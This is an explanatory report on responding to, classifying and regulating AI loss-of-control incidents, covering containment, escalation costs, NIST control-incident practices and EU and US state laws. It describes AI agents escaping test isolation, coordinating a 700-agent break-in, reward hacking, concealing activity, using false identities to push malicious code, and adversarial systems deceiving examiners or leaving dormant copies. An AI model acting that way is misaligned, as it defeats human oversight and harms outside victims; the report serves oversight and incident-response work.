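Containment cuts off what an AI system depends on, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. This stops the system from operating freely but may leave it intact. If people then restore the networks, the system could operate freely again, so he adds a separate step to remove the threat.

After an accident, removing the threat may only require turning off the mechanism through which several agents were coordinating. An adversarial system is much harder to remove, because it may have left dormant copies or may deceive the people examining it. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting equipment in a "safe mode" and keeping it there until checks are complete. Replacing the affected networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence that the system was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do this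 unless the incident had already come close to an existential catastrophe.

Thorough checks prolong the damage from containment, and several days without digital networks could disrupt supplies of food and medicine. A government might reasonably reconnect hospitals under close supervision before it is certain that the threat has gone, while leaving other networks off.

### Preparing for cases nobody could reverse

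Only preparation helps in the impossible cases. Gruetzemacher calls this preparation resilience and wants it to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones. Robots' hardware could require regular authorisation from equipment under human control, so that no software could override the requirement. Large power plants could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network, and require two people to approve a restart. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so people would not have to outwit a more intelligent system.

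Resilience also makes containment less harmful, because people can rely on food reserves and backup power when a government shuts down a network. Leaders may then be more willing to order a shutdown in time. Gruetzemacher adds that this willingness could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. That is speculative, since it requires a system that weighs its chances and would rather wait than risk failure, but the other benefits do not depend on it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience more generally because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

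Gruetzemacher describes resilience as politically tractable, but he also wants experts to identify every scenario in which people could not regain control, and he concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a project. Responders also could not confidently recognise such a scenario while it was happening. The category of impossible cases is useful for deciding what to build, but during an incident it could encourage people to give up when they might still be able to stop the system.

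### Who detects, decides and coordinates

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) address both more fully in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found that detection depends mainly on AI developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few independent checks. They recommend that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

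**Decisions** are less settled, because no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. OpenAI says its teams already work through a range of scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. But a developer's procedure covers only the developer's own actions. The Cato Institute argues that a company's internal warning should not justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny, so governments would need to arrange for outside experts to examine the evidence within hours.

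**Coordination** is the joint responsibility of developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that governments in the exercises had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share, and that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. Some governments do at least list AI among their emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

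### When nobody knows who is responsible

The choice between a circuit breaker and escalation depends on whether the event is adversarial, and responders may not know. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four exercises for RAND in which about 50 people, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not learn until the second half of the exercise that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

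Before that, the players' preferred response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

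Gruetzemacher's two categories would not have resolved this, because two of the players' three suspects were human and his adversarial category covers only AI systems. A response plan therefore also needs to cover people who use AI as a weapon.

The players did find some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to tell quickly whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. The exercises are good evidence of what decision-makers would ask for, but not of what would work, because the culprit in the script was always an AI.

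### How sure must responders be?

Some decisions cannot wait for a diagnosis. Suppose that escalating costs $1 billion, whether or not it turns out to be necessary, and that failing to escalate against an adversarial system costs $100 billion. If *p* is the probability that the system is adversarial and *f* is the share of the loss that escalation would prevent, escalating pays on average when:

p × f × $100 billion > $1 billion

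If escalation prevents the whole loss, it pays above a probability of 1%. The threshold rises as escalation becomes less effective.

| Share of the loss prevented | Escalation pays above |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A quarter | 4% |
| A tenth | 10% |
| A hundredth | Never |

The lower rows may be more realistic for a system that has spread around the world. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, concludes that existing technical tools for countering such a system are unlikely to be reliable or effective.

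The cost of escalating matters just as much. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt the many businesses that rely on it. If a shutdown cost $20 billion and prevented half of the $100 billion loss, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of that loss were above 40%.

A third option is to investigate before deciding whether to escalate. Suppose a day's investigation would reveal for certain whether the system was adversarial, but an adversarial system would do $10 billion of damage in that day. Escalation would then cost $1 billion and prevent the other $90 billion of damage. Investigating first therefore costs $11 billion if the system is adversarial and, ignoring the investigators' wages, nothing if it is not. Escalating immediately is better only if the probability that the system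 is adversarial is above about 9%. Between 1% and 9%, escalating immediately is better than doing nothing, but investigating first is better than either.

Nobody has good figures for these probabilities, so the calculation is most useful when it strongly favors one option. It also leaves out a practical problem with low thresholds. If responders escalated every time the probability was exactly 1%, they would be wrong 99 times in 100, and the public might not cooperate the one time escalation was necessary.

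### Dependence has no switch

Gruetzemacher counts gradual disempowerment as an accident, which would make a circuit breaker the planned response. He acknowledges that this "slow capture" takes years, as people lose skills and oversight decays. But he recommends circuit breakers on the grounds that accidental dynamics stop once people separate the systems involved. That was true of the trading algorithms in the flash crash, but disconnecting an AI system does not restore the skills people have lost.

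It is also unclear what would trip the breaker. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to set and pursue their own aims. Suppose the grid company needs 12 engineers to run its schedule by hand, only four still can, and training the others takes two years. Shutting the agent off automatically would turn this dependence into an immediate emergency. The company should instead keep the agent running under limits and gradually hand work back to staff as they relearn it. Planning for dependence therefore fits better under resilience than under accidents.

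### A response plan for the grid company

Gruetzemacher's definition may exclude the nine hours, but his scheme still has categories for such cases. He uses "sub-LOC" for an accident with a straightforward path back to control, and "nuisance rogue" for a system that resists people but is weak enough to contain without much difficulty. Either way, the response would stay within Class 0, and the supervisor can begin it without knowing the system's motive.

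If planning by hand for a day costs the company $2 million, closing the agents' link recovers that cost if it prevents about half a minute of losses. The company can base later steps on whether the orders continue. Eurasia Review similarly argues that people can judge that control has failed without proof that the machine intended to defy anyone.

| When | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| An order arrives from a suspended job | The equipment rejects it, brings the current step to a safe end and closes the agents' link | Automatic |
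| The next few minutes | Staff check that the orders have stopped, save the message log and start planning by hand | Shift supervisor |
| Orders still arrive | Staff isolate the control network, and the vendor cuts off the agents' access to their model | Head of operations |
| Before reconnecting | Staff end every delegated job, cancel the agents' credentials and find out whether the second agent received the suspension | Security manager, with the vendor |
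| Restart | An agent may draft orders but not send them until it passes tests | Head of operations |

The cause matters most at the fourth step. If the suspension command never reached the second agent, the company can reconnect it once engineers have repaired and tested the command. If the agent received the command and kept working, the company should keep it disconnected and warn the vendor that other customers may have the same problem.

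A more capable adversary could use the minutes between these steps to spread, so a developer testing its most advanced model should isolate it fully at the first sign of trouble. Gruetzemacher thinks developers are probably the only ones who could keep a truly adversarial incident within Class 0. Stopping a test for a day also would not leave anyone without electricity.

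## Classifying real incidents and checking whether the schemes agree

Once staff at the grid company have disconnected the agents, they have to record what kind of event it was. Since 16 October 2026 they have been able to use a US government category from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

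"Super intelligence", or SI, here means artificial intelligence, not a machine smarter than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

### What counts as a control incident

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the two new definitions. In an *SI control incident*, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or ensure human oversight. An *SI control near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident, although the risk was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

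Neither definition requires harm or specifies how long people must lose control, so an agent that breaks an important limit for ten seconds and damages nothing can still cause a control incident.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example if an agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

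An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and actions by a *backdoored* model, which somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave in certain circumstances. In both cases, the agencies treat the agent as following an attacker's instructions.

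The exclusion makes sense for learning from incidents. If an attacker's hidden text caused the behaviour, the developer needs to find out how the text reached the agent and why the agent obeyed it. Otherwise, the developer has to look at the agent's training and task. But some events won't fit either case neatly. An agent might follow a planted instruction to open one file, then break into a second system that the attacker never mentioned. The break-in arguably wasn't instructed, so investigators would have to classify the two actions separately before they could classify the event.

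The grid case reveals a larger gap.

| Finding | US category |
|---|---|
| The second agent received the suspension and kept sending orders | Control incident |
| The second agent skipped a required approval to finish its job | Control incident |
| The second agent prepared orders without approval, but staff cut its connection before it sent any | Near miss |
| An attacker's hidden text told the second agent to continue | Cybersecurity incident only |
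| The suspension never reached the second agent | Unclear |
| Staff knowingly left the agent running because they depended on it | Probably neither |

If the suspension never arrived, the second agent was carrying out the last instruction it had received. National Law Review's test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and this agent did not. The company could therefore lose $2 billion through a failure of control without having a control incident under this definition. One could argue that the suspension withdrew the instruction whether or not the agent knew, which would make the later orders uninstructed. A company that adopts the definition should choose between these readings in advance. The second is safer because an operator needs a record of every suspension that failed.

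### Ten practices in five stages

The agencies built the practices on NIST's existing advice for cybersecurity incidents.

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, approved network connections only, and a quick way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors, and a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
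| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keeping agents away from logs, and testing monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keeping model weights, test environments, time-stamped logs and the actions that controls rejected |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping the affected agents, pausing similar ones and revoking credentials |
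| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding from trusted copies and testing every control before a restart |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and sharing timelines |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then sharing details of incidents and near misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

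Much of this would be familiar to any security team, except that the agencies expect the agent itself to work against the controls. They want operators to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to treat any output a monitor reads as a possible attack on that monitor. They recommend that people check key facts in an investigation, and that any AI model used for cross-checking come from a different family. They also recommend placing *canaries*, decoys that an agent could reach only by leaving its permitted area.

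Operators can use AI systems to attack and test their controls before deployment. But *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, from The Vanguard USA, quotes a warning against doing this unless "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". Otherwise the test could cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent.

As part of the seventh practice, staff can replay the agent's recorded actions against the repaired controls before a restart to see whether the controls stop them. The grid company could send the second agent's orders to a simulation of the switching equipment. If the simulation still accepted any of them, the repair would have failed, regardless of what the engineers believed about the cause.

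For incidents during training, the agencies also recommend "training-safe" recovery, which should neither reinforce the model's behaviour nor make it harder to detect. Training the model on the incident and penalising what it did can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

### Outside victims

The practices are mostly for the organisation running the agent, but other organisations often suffer the damage. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time.

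His best evidence is how long it took to detect, confirm or report incidents. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government health portal. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations delete their access logs after 90 days. Under that policy, the Australian agency would have had six days to save its records of the breach, and the three companies would already have lost theirs.

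He also objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor omits digital identities, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems. A victim's account records are valuable because the agent did not write them. They also show what the victim has to repair, since stopping the agent does not cancel access it already has.

The agencies' eighth practice partly addresses this. It covers victims who were not the agent's final target, and includes sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. The agencies also say that the practices may apply to organisations that deploy agents. But a voluntary practice cannot make a developer notify anyone promptly, so an organisation that buys an agent should put a notification deadline in the contract. Other organisations online have no contract with the developer, and can protect themselves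 only by keeping their logs for longer.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its planned update to its incident-response advice, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part could cover the suspension that never arrived, but NIST has not committed to writing it.

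### When the cause is still unknown

Excluding prompt injection also assumes that somebody can tell whether an attacker was involved. A BleepingComputer article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, disputes this. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, responders often have to act before they know what an agent intended, but they do have an account name, a set of permissions and a log of actions. They should therefore first ask whose credentials the agent used, and only later why it acted.

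This is good advice for the first hour and largely compatible with the practices. Staff can stop the affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials and save the evidence without knowing the cause. They need to know the cause to classify the incident and repair the system, but those steps usually come later.

The test is also less demanding than the criticism suggests. Investigators only have to find out whether somebody told the agent to act, not what the agent wanted. If they have kept everything the agent read, they can search it for planted instructions. They may still miss a well-hidden one, and a backdoor in the model may leave no trace in the logs. There is also a lot to search. BeyondTrust found that coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request.

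Trying to reproduce the event may not settle the question either. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a copy of the agent behaves well in ten replays, the original action may have been rare.

An investigator should therefore be able to record an event as a "suspected control incident" and change the entry later. Otherwise, a company that prefers not to report a control incident could keep citing a possible attacker until someone ruled that out.

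### Four cases from 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, even though they were supposed to have no internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

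Accounts differ on why the agents acted this way. According to Lebanon24, MIT Technology Review reported that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

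In tests in July, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, deliberately allowed them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real projects and people. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes one agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. SoftwareSeni's *AI Model Risk and Rogue Agents* quotes the institute as saying this was the first time such risks had appeared "this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

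**The Medicare portal, June.** An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. TechRadar identifies the system as the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that runs the health insurance scheme. The public learned of the breach in September.

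In November, OpenAI disclosed scripts that were meant to copy email but never ran. This is the mildest of the four cases, and it tests how each scheme treats an event that could have happened but did not.

### One table for all four

The classifications below apply the rules from earlier sections. For the US category, they also apply the October definitions to events that predate their publication.

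| Case | EU definition | Safety Report, 2026 | Likely cause | Degree | US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | No | Reward hacking, with some evasion of oversight | Deviation, if losses stayed below $1.4 billion | Control incident |
| UK tests | Probably, for that test set-up | No | Assigned task by a forbidden route | No harm to grade | Control incident |
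| Medicare portal | Unclear from one event | No | Probably a forbidden route | Deviation, if measured by cost | Control incident, unless something the agent read told it to break in |
| Email scripts | Doubtful | No | Unknown | No harm to grade | Near miss, if an agent wrote them uninstructed and might have run them |

The EU and Safety Report columns disagree because the two definitions differ on how persistent a loss of control must be. Under the EU wording, people may have lost control if they could not reliably direct the model for a time. The Safety Report requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which was not true in any of these cases. It therefore classifies a script that never ran the same way as an attack by 700 agents. That is sensible for a definition of catastrophe, but it makes the definition useless for comparing these incidents.

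Its "no" for the Medicare portal also refers only to control of the agent. If an agent copied medical records, nobody could be sure of getting every copy back, even after the agent had stopped.

The EU and US columns disagree because the EU definition concerns people's ability to direct a model reliably, while a single significant breach is enough for a US control incident. One breach does not show that people lack that ability. The UK tests are better evidence, since agents broke their limits in about 8% of runs, and few operators would call that reliable. However, the institute chose conditions that would reveal the agents' maximum abilities, so the figure is weak evidence about the products that customers use. For the Medicare case, an assessor would need to know how many similar research tasks ended without a break-in.

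The uncertainty over "or" in the EU wording affects the classification of the Hugging Face attack most. If people must lose all three abilities, the attack does not qualify, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it knew about them. But OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until days after the attack began, so an assessor who thinks people must know about an agent to control it might still decide that the attack qualifies.

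The degrees and the US categories differ over harm. The malicious code from the agent with the false identities nearly got into the project, but the maintainer refused it, so in everyday language the case was a near miss. The US scheme counts it as a full incident because the test is whether the agent broke its limits, and this agent had crossed a serious boundary. A company that records "near misses" in the everyday sense will therefore have different totals from one that uses the agencies' definition.

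Apollo Research's formula cannot score this case, because a loss of $0 has no logarithm. The written description of a Deviation can cover it, because it includes inconvenience, and the maintainer was inconvenienced. For the Medicare breach, a dollar scale records the financial cost but gives no weight to the exposure of private information unless somebody puts a price on it.

The two accounts of the agents' motive at Hugging Face imply slightly different causes. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, this was reward hacking. If they were trying to understand the scoring, the score had become their objective, and other evaluations might produce the same behaviour even with no answers to steal. A developer could respond to the first by protecting the answers, while the second would call for changes to training. The cause is also partly active loss of control, because some agents explored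 ways to conceal what they were doing.

The email scripts are the hardest to classify. If a person asked for them, there was no control incident. If an agent wrote them without being asked and might have run them, the case is a near miss. But writing them could itself count as a significant uninstructed action, for instance if the operator had forbidden the agent to prepare tools for use outside its task. The agencies' definition leaves "significant" to the operator's judgement, so two careful companies could report the same event differently.

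### Were these ordinary security failures?

Some security specialists see little new in these incidents. ITPro notes that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, says in the article that an agent optimises for finishing its task and does not reliably understand boundaries a human employee would take for granted. On this view, the remedy is better security, and talk of losing control distracts from it.

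Anthropic's incidents support this view best. TechRadar reports that the company mainly blamed operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, test machines were connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If the exercise told the models to break into whatever machines they found, they did roughly what they were asked, and the people running the test mistook real targets for simulated ones.

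The same explanation does not work for the UK tests, because the institute allowed internet access on purpose. In most of the runs, agents had an opportunity to misbehave, but investigators found no unsanctioned action. Access explains how the other agents could contact a real maintainer, but not why one of them invented false identities to do so.

One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine a fixed script in the agent's place. If the script were connected to the internet by mistake, it would still run only its listed steps. If those steps targeted the wrong machines and did damage, security engineers would rightly call this a misconfiguration. But the script would not look for a way out of its test environment or coordinate an attack with 700 others. When an event depends on the agent choosing steps that nobody listed, the agent's behaviour is part of the cause, even if a misconfiguration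 made those steps possible.

The agencies accept that an incident can be both a control incident and the result of poor security. Their examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness that somebody left by mistake, so an incident still counts if the operator admits to poor security. Classifying it this way doesn't excuse the operator either. Evgeny Zaretskov, a security chief quoted by ITPro, points out that the company chose the system, connected it and decided what authority to give it.

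The sceptics are right that better access limits would have prevented much of the harm, and these cases can be explained without a machine outwitting its operators. But if investigators record only the misconfigurations, they will miss how often agents exploit them, and they need to know that to tell whether newer agents are becoming harder to contain.

### Counting incidents

Researchers need to know what counts as one incident before they can compare databases. The UK tests could count as one incident (the evaluation), ten (the runs) or 19 (the actions). The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700. A TechRadar writer found roughly 30 disclosed accounts but puts the likely total at more than 80, based on his own tally of company reports and documented instances. According to ITPro, OpenAI and Anthropic are looking into agent breaches that may number in the tens of thousands.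 These figures may be counts of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Rates are also hard to compare. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, about one in 23,500. The UK institute's rate was about one run in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. Some of the difference must come from the conditions, since the institute was testing for maximum capabilities with some safeguards off. Some may come from detection, because a laboratory can disclose only the incidents it notices.

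Overlapping categories cause another counting problem. Suppose a database has 30 control incidents and 30 cybersecurity incidents, and 20 events are in both categories. The database has 40 events in total, but adding the two categories gives 60.

A good database would store facts as well as labels, so that researchers could reclassify old events when definitions change. Eurasia Review suggests that each report cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. With those entries, a researcher could apply any of the definitions in the table. The database would also need separate entries for the cause and for the number of runs or tasks in which nothing went wrong.

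### Checking a scheme for gaps and overlaps

An organisation can test a classification scheme before relying on it. It should first collect real cases and add invented ones that are likely to be hard to classify, such as an agent that never receives a stop command. At least two people then classify every case separately, using only the written rules.

A *gap* is a case that fits no category. The lost suspension may be one for the US scheme. Another may be an exercise in In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), in which a data scientist finds that a tool for detecting fake videos is biased, with serious consequences for relations between countries. Nobody attacked the tool and it took no uninstructed action, so the case would be neither a cybersecurity incident nor a control incident. A gap is acceptable if the designers intended it. But staff may put such cases in the nearest category,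 which would then gradually lose its meaning.

An *overlap* is a case that fits more than one category. Some overlaps are useful. For example, Hugging Face needed to treat the attack as an intrusion, while OpenAI needed to study its agents. Overlaps cause problems when people must choose one category. In Yampolskiy's grid, for instance, an undetected bug belongs both before and after deployment. The designers can then add a rule for which category takes priority, or split the scheme into separate questions.

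When two people classify an incident differently, the designers should find out why. If the two people read a word such as "significant" differently, the rule needs an example or a threshold. If they assumed different facts, for instance about whether an agent received a command, the scheme needs an "unknown" entry, because rewording the rule won't help. The designers should then test the revised rules on new cases, since the same people will naturally agree about cases they have already discussed.

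### Measuring agreement between classifiers

The simplest measure is the share of cases that two people put in the same category. But they would agree on some cases even if they chose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two investigators independently decide whether each of 100 events is a control incident.

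| | Second investigator: yes | Second investigator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investigator: yes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First investigator: no | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two investigators agree on 70 of the 100 events. Each says "yes" half the time, so by chance both would say "yes" to 25% of the events and "no" to another 25%, agreeing on 50% in total. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, which means the investigators achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

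The 70% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. If the classification determined whether an event legally had to be reported, the outcome for 30 of the 100 events would depend on which investigator classified them.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose both investigators say "no" to 90 of the 100 events, and they agree on 90 events overall. Chance agreement is now 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and kappa is only about 0.44. The investigators agree far more often than before, yet kappa hardly changes. This matters for serious incidents, which are rare, so anyone who publishes kappa should also publish the full table.

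Even with 100 events, an estimated kappa of 0.4 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.58. Four cases like those above can show that a rule is ambiguous, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of agreement.

Published studies have measured how well raters agree on related tasks. The Loss of Control Observatory's two human reviewers reached an agreement of 0.70 when judging how strong the evidence of misbehaviour was. The raters in the review by Uuk and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.24 when grading experiments. Neither group had to decide what caused an incident or how severe it was, so the US categories and Apollo Research's degrees need to be tested separately.

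If trained investigators with the same evidence cannot agree on when a category applies, nobody should attach a legal duty or an automatic shutdown to it. Low agreement is therefore more informative than high agreement, which would not prove that a scheme is useful.

The grid company could run a small version of this test in an afternoon. It could write 20 short accounts of possible events, have the shift supervisors classify them separately, and look at the ones they disagree on. If half the supervisors thought a lost suspension was a control incident and half did not, the company would discover the disagreement before it had to report a real incident.

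## Writing the categories into law and company safety rules

Disagreement among the grid company's shift supervisors over which category applies matters little until a law attaches a duty to one of the categories. The category then determines who has to report, to which office and how soon. Apollo Research counts the European Union's code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill among the legal frameworks that address loss of control. Most of the duties in force fall on the companies that develop the most advanced models, so the grid company has a small part in the rest of this section.

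### The EU code: one category for assessment, another for reporting

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how to do this. Signing it is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance in other ways. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

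Signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of possible sources.

| Kind of source | Number listed | Examples that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Evading human oversight; planning over long periods; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; controlling physical systems |
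| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent; harmful resistance to changes in its goals; colluding with other AI systems; unreliable performance |
| Affordances and context | 13 | Access to tools or critical infrastructure; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI systems |

This list is broader than most of the research behind it. It includes unreliable performance and poor coordination between systems, so a provider could use it to find a pure malfunction such as the lost suspension. But the Code covers models, not the systems that other companies build with them. Providers have to consider those systems only as far as they can reasonably foresee them, and a model provider may not know about the grid company.

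Before placing a model on the market, a signatory identifies the model's risks and writes scenarios for them. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

For each of the four specified risks, that decision depends on *tiers*, which are levels of risk that the signatory defines for itself. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. This focus on capabilities suits weapons knowledge better than loss of control, because an agent with ordinary abilities can keep working after an attempt to suspend it fails.

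Incident reporting follows a different classification, based on harm.

| What the model contributed to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

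Loss of control does not appear in this table. A signatory must assess the risk of losing control in advance, but an actual loss of control starts a deadline only if it causes one of the listed harms. The deadline is counted from the day the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The signatory must then send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, and the word "serious" does leave much to the company's judgement.

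### California's triggers

Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that these developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four:

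1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

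A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

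The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law therefore covers loss of control in two places, under different conditions. Evading control counts under the second incident only if the damage is enormous. The third incident requires an injury but no minimum amount of damage, so a single injury such as a broken arm is enough. The statute does not define "loss of control", so all the disagreements over definitions described earlier apply to the third incident.

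### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three states define catastrophic risk consistently. An Illinois General Assembly amendment to the bill includes the same phrase about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

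| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections but kept the 72-hour rule. Illinois has both outside audits and whistleblower protections. It also has a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic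 risks*.

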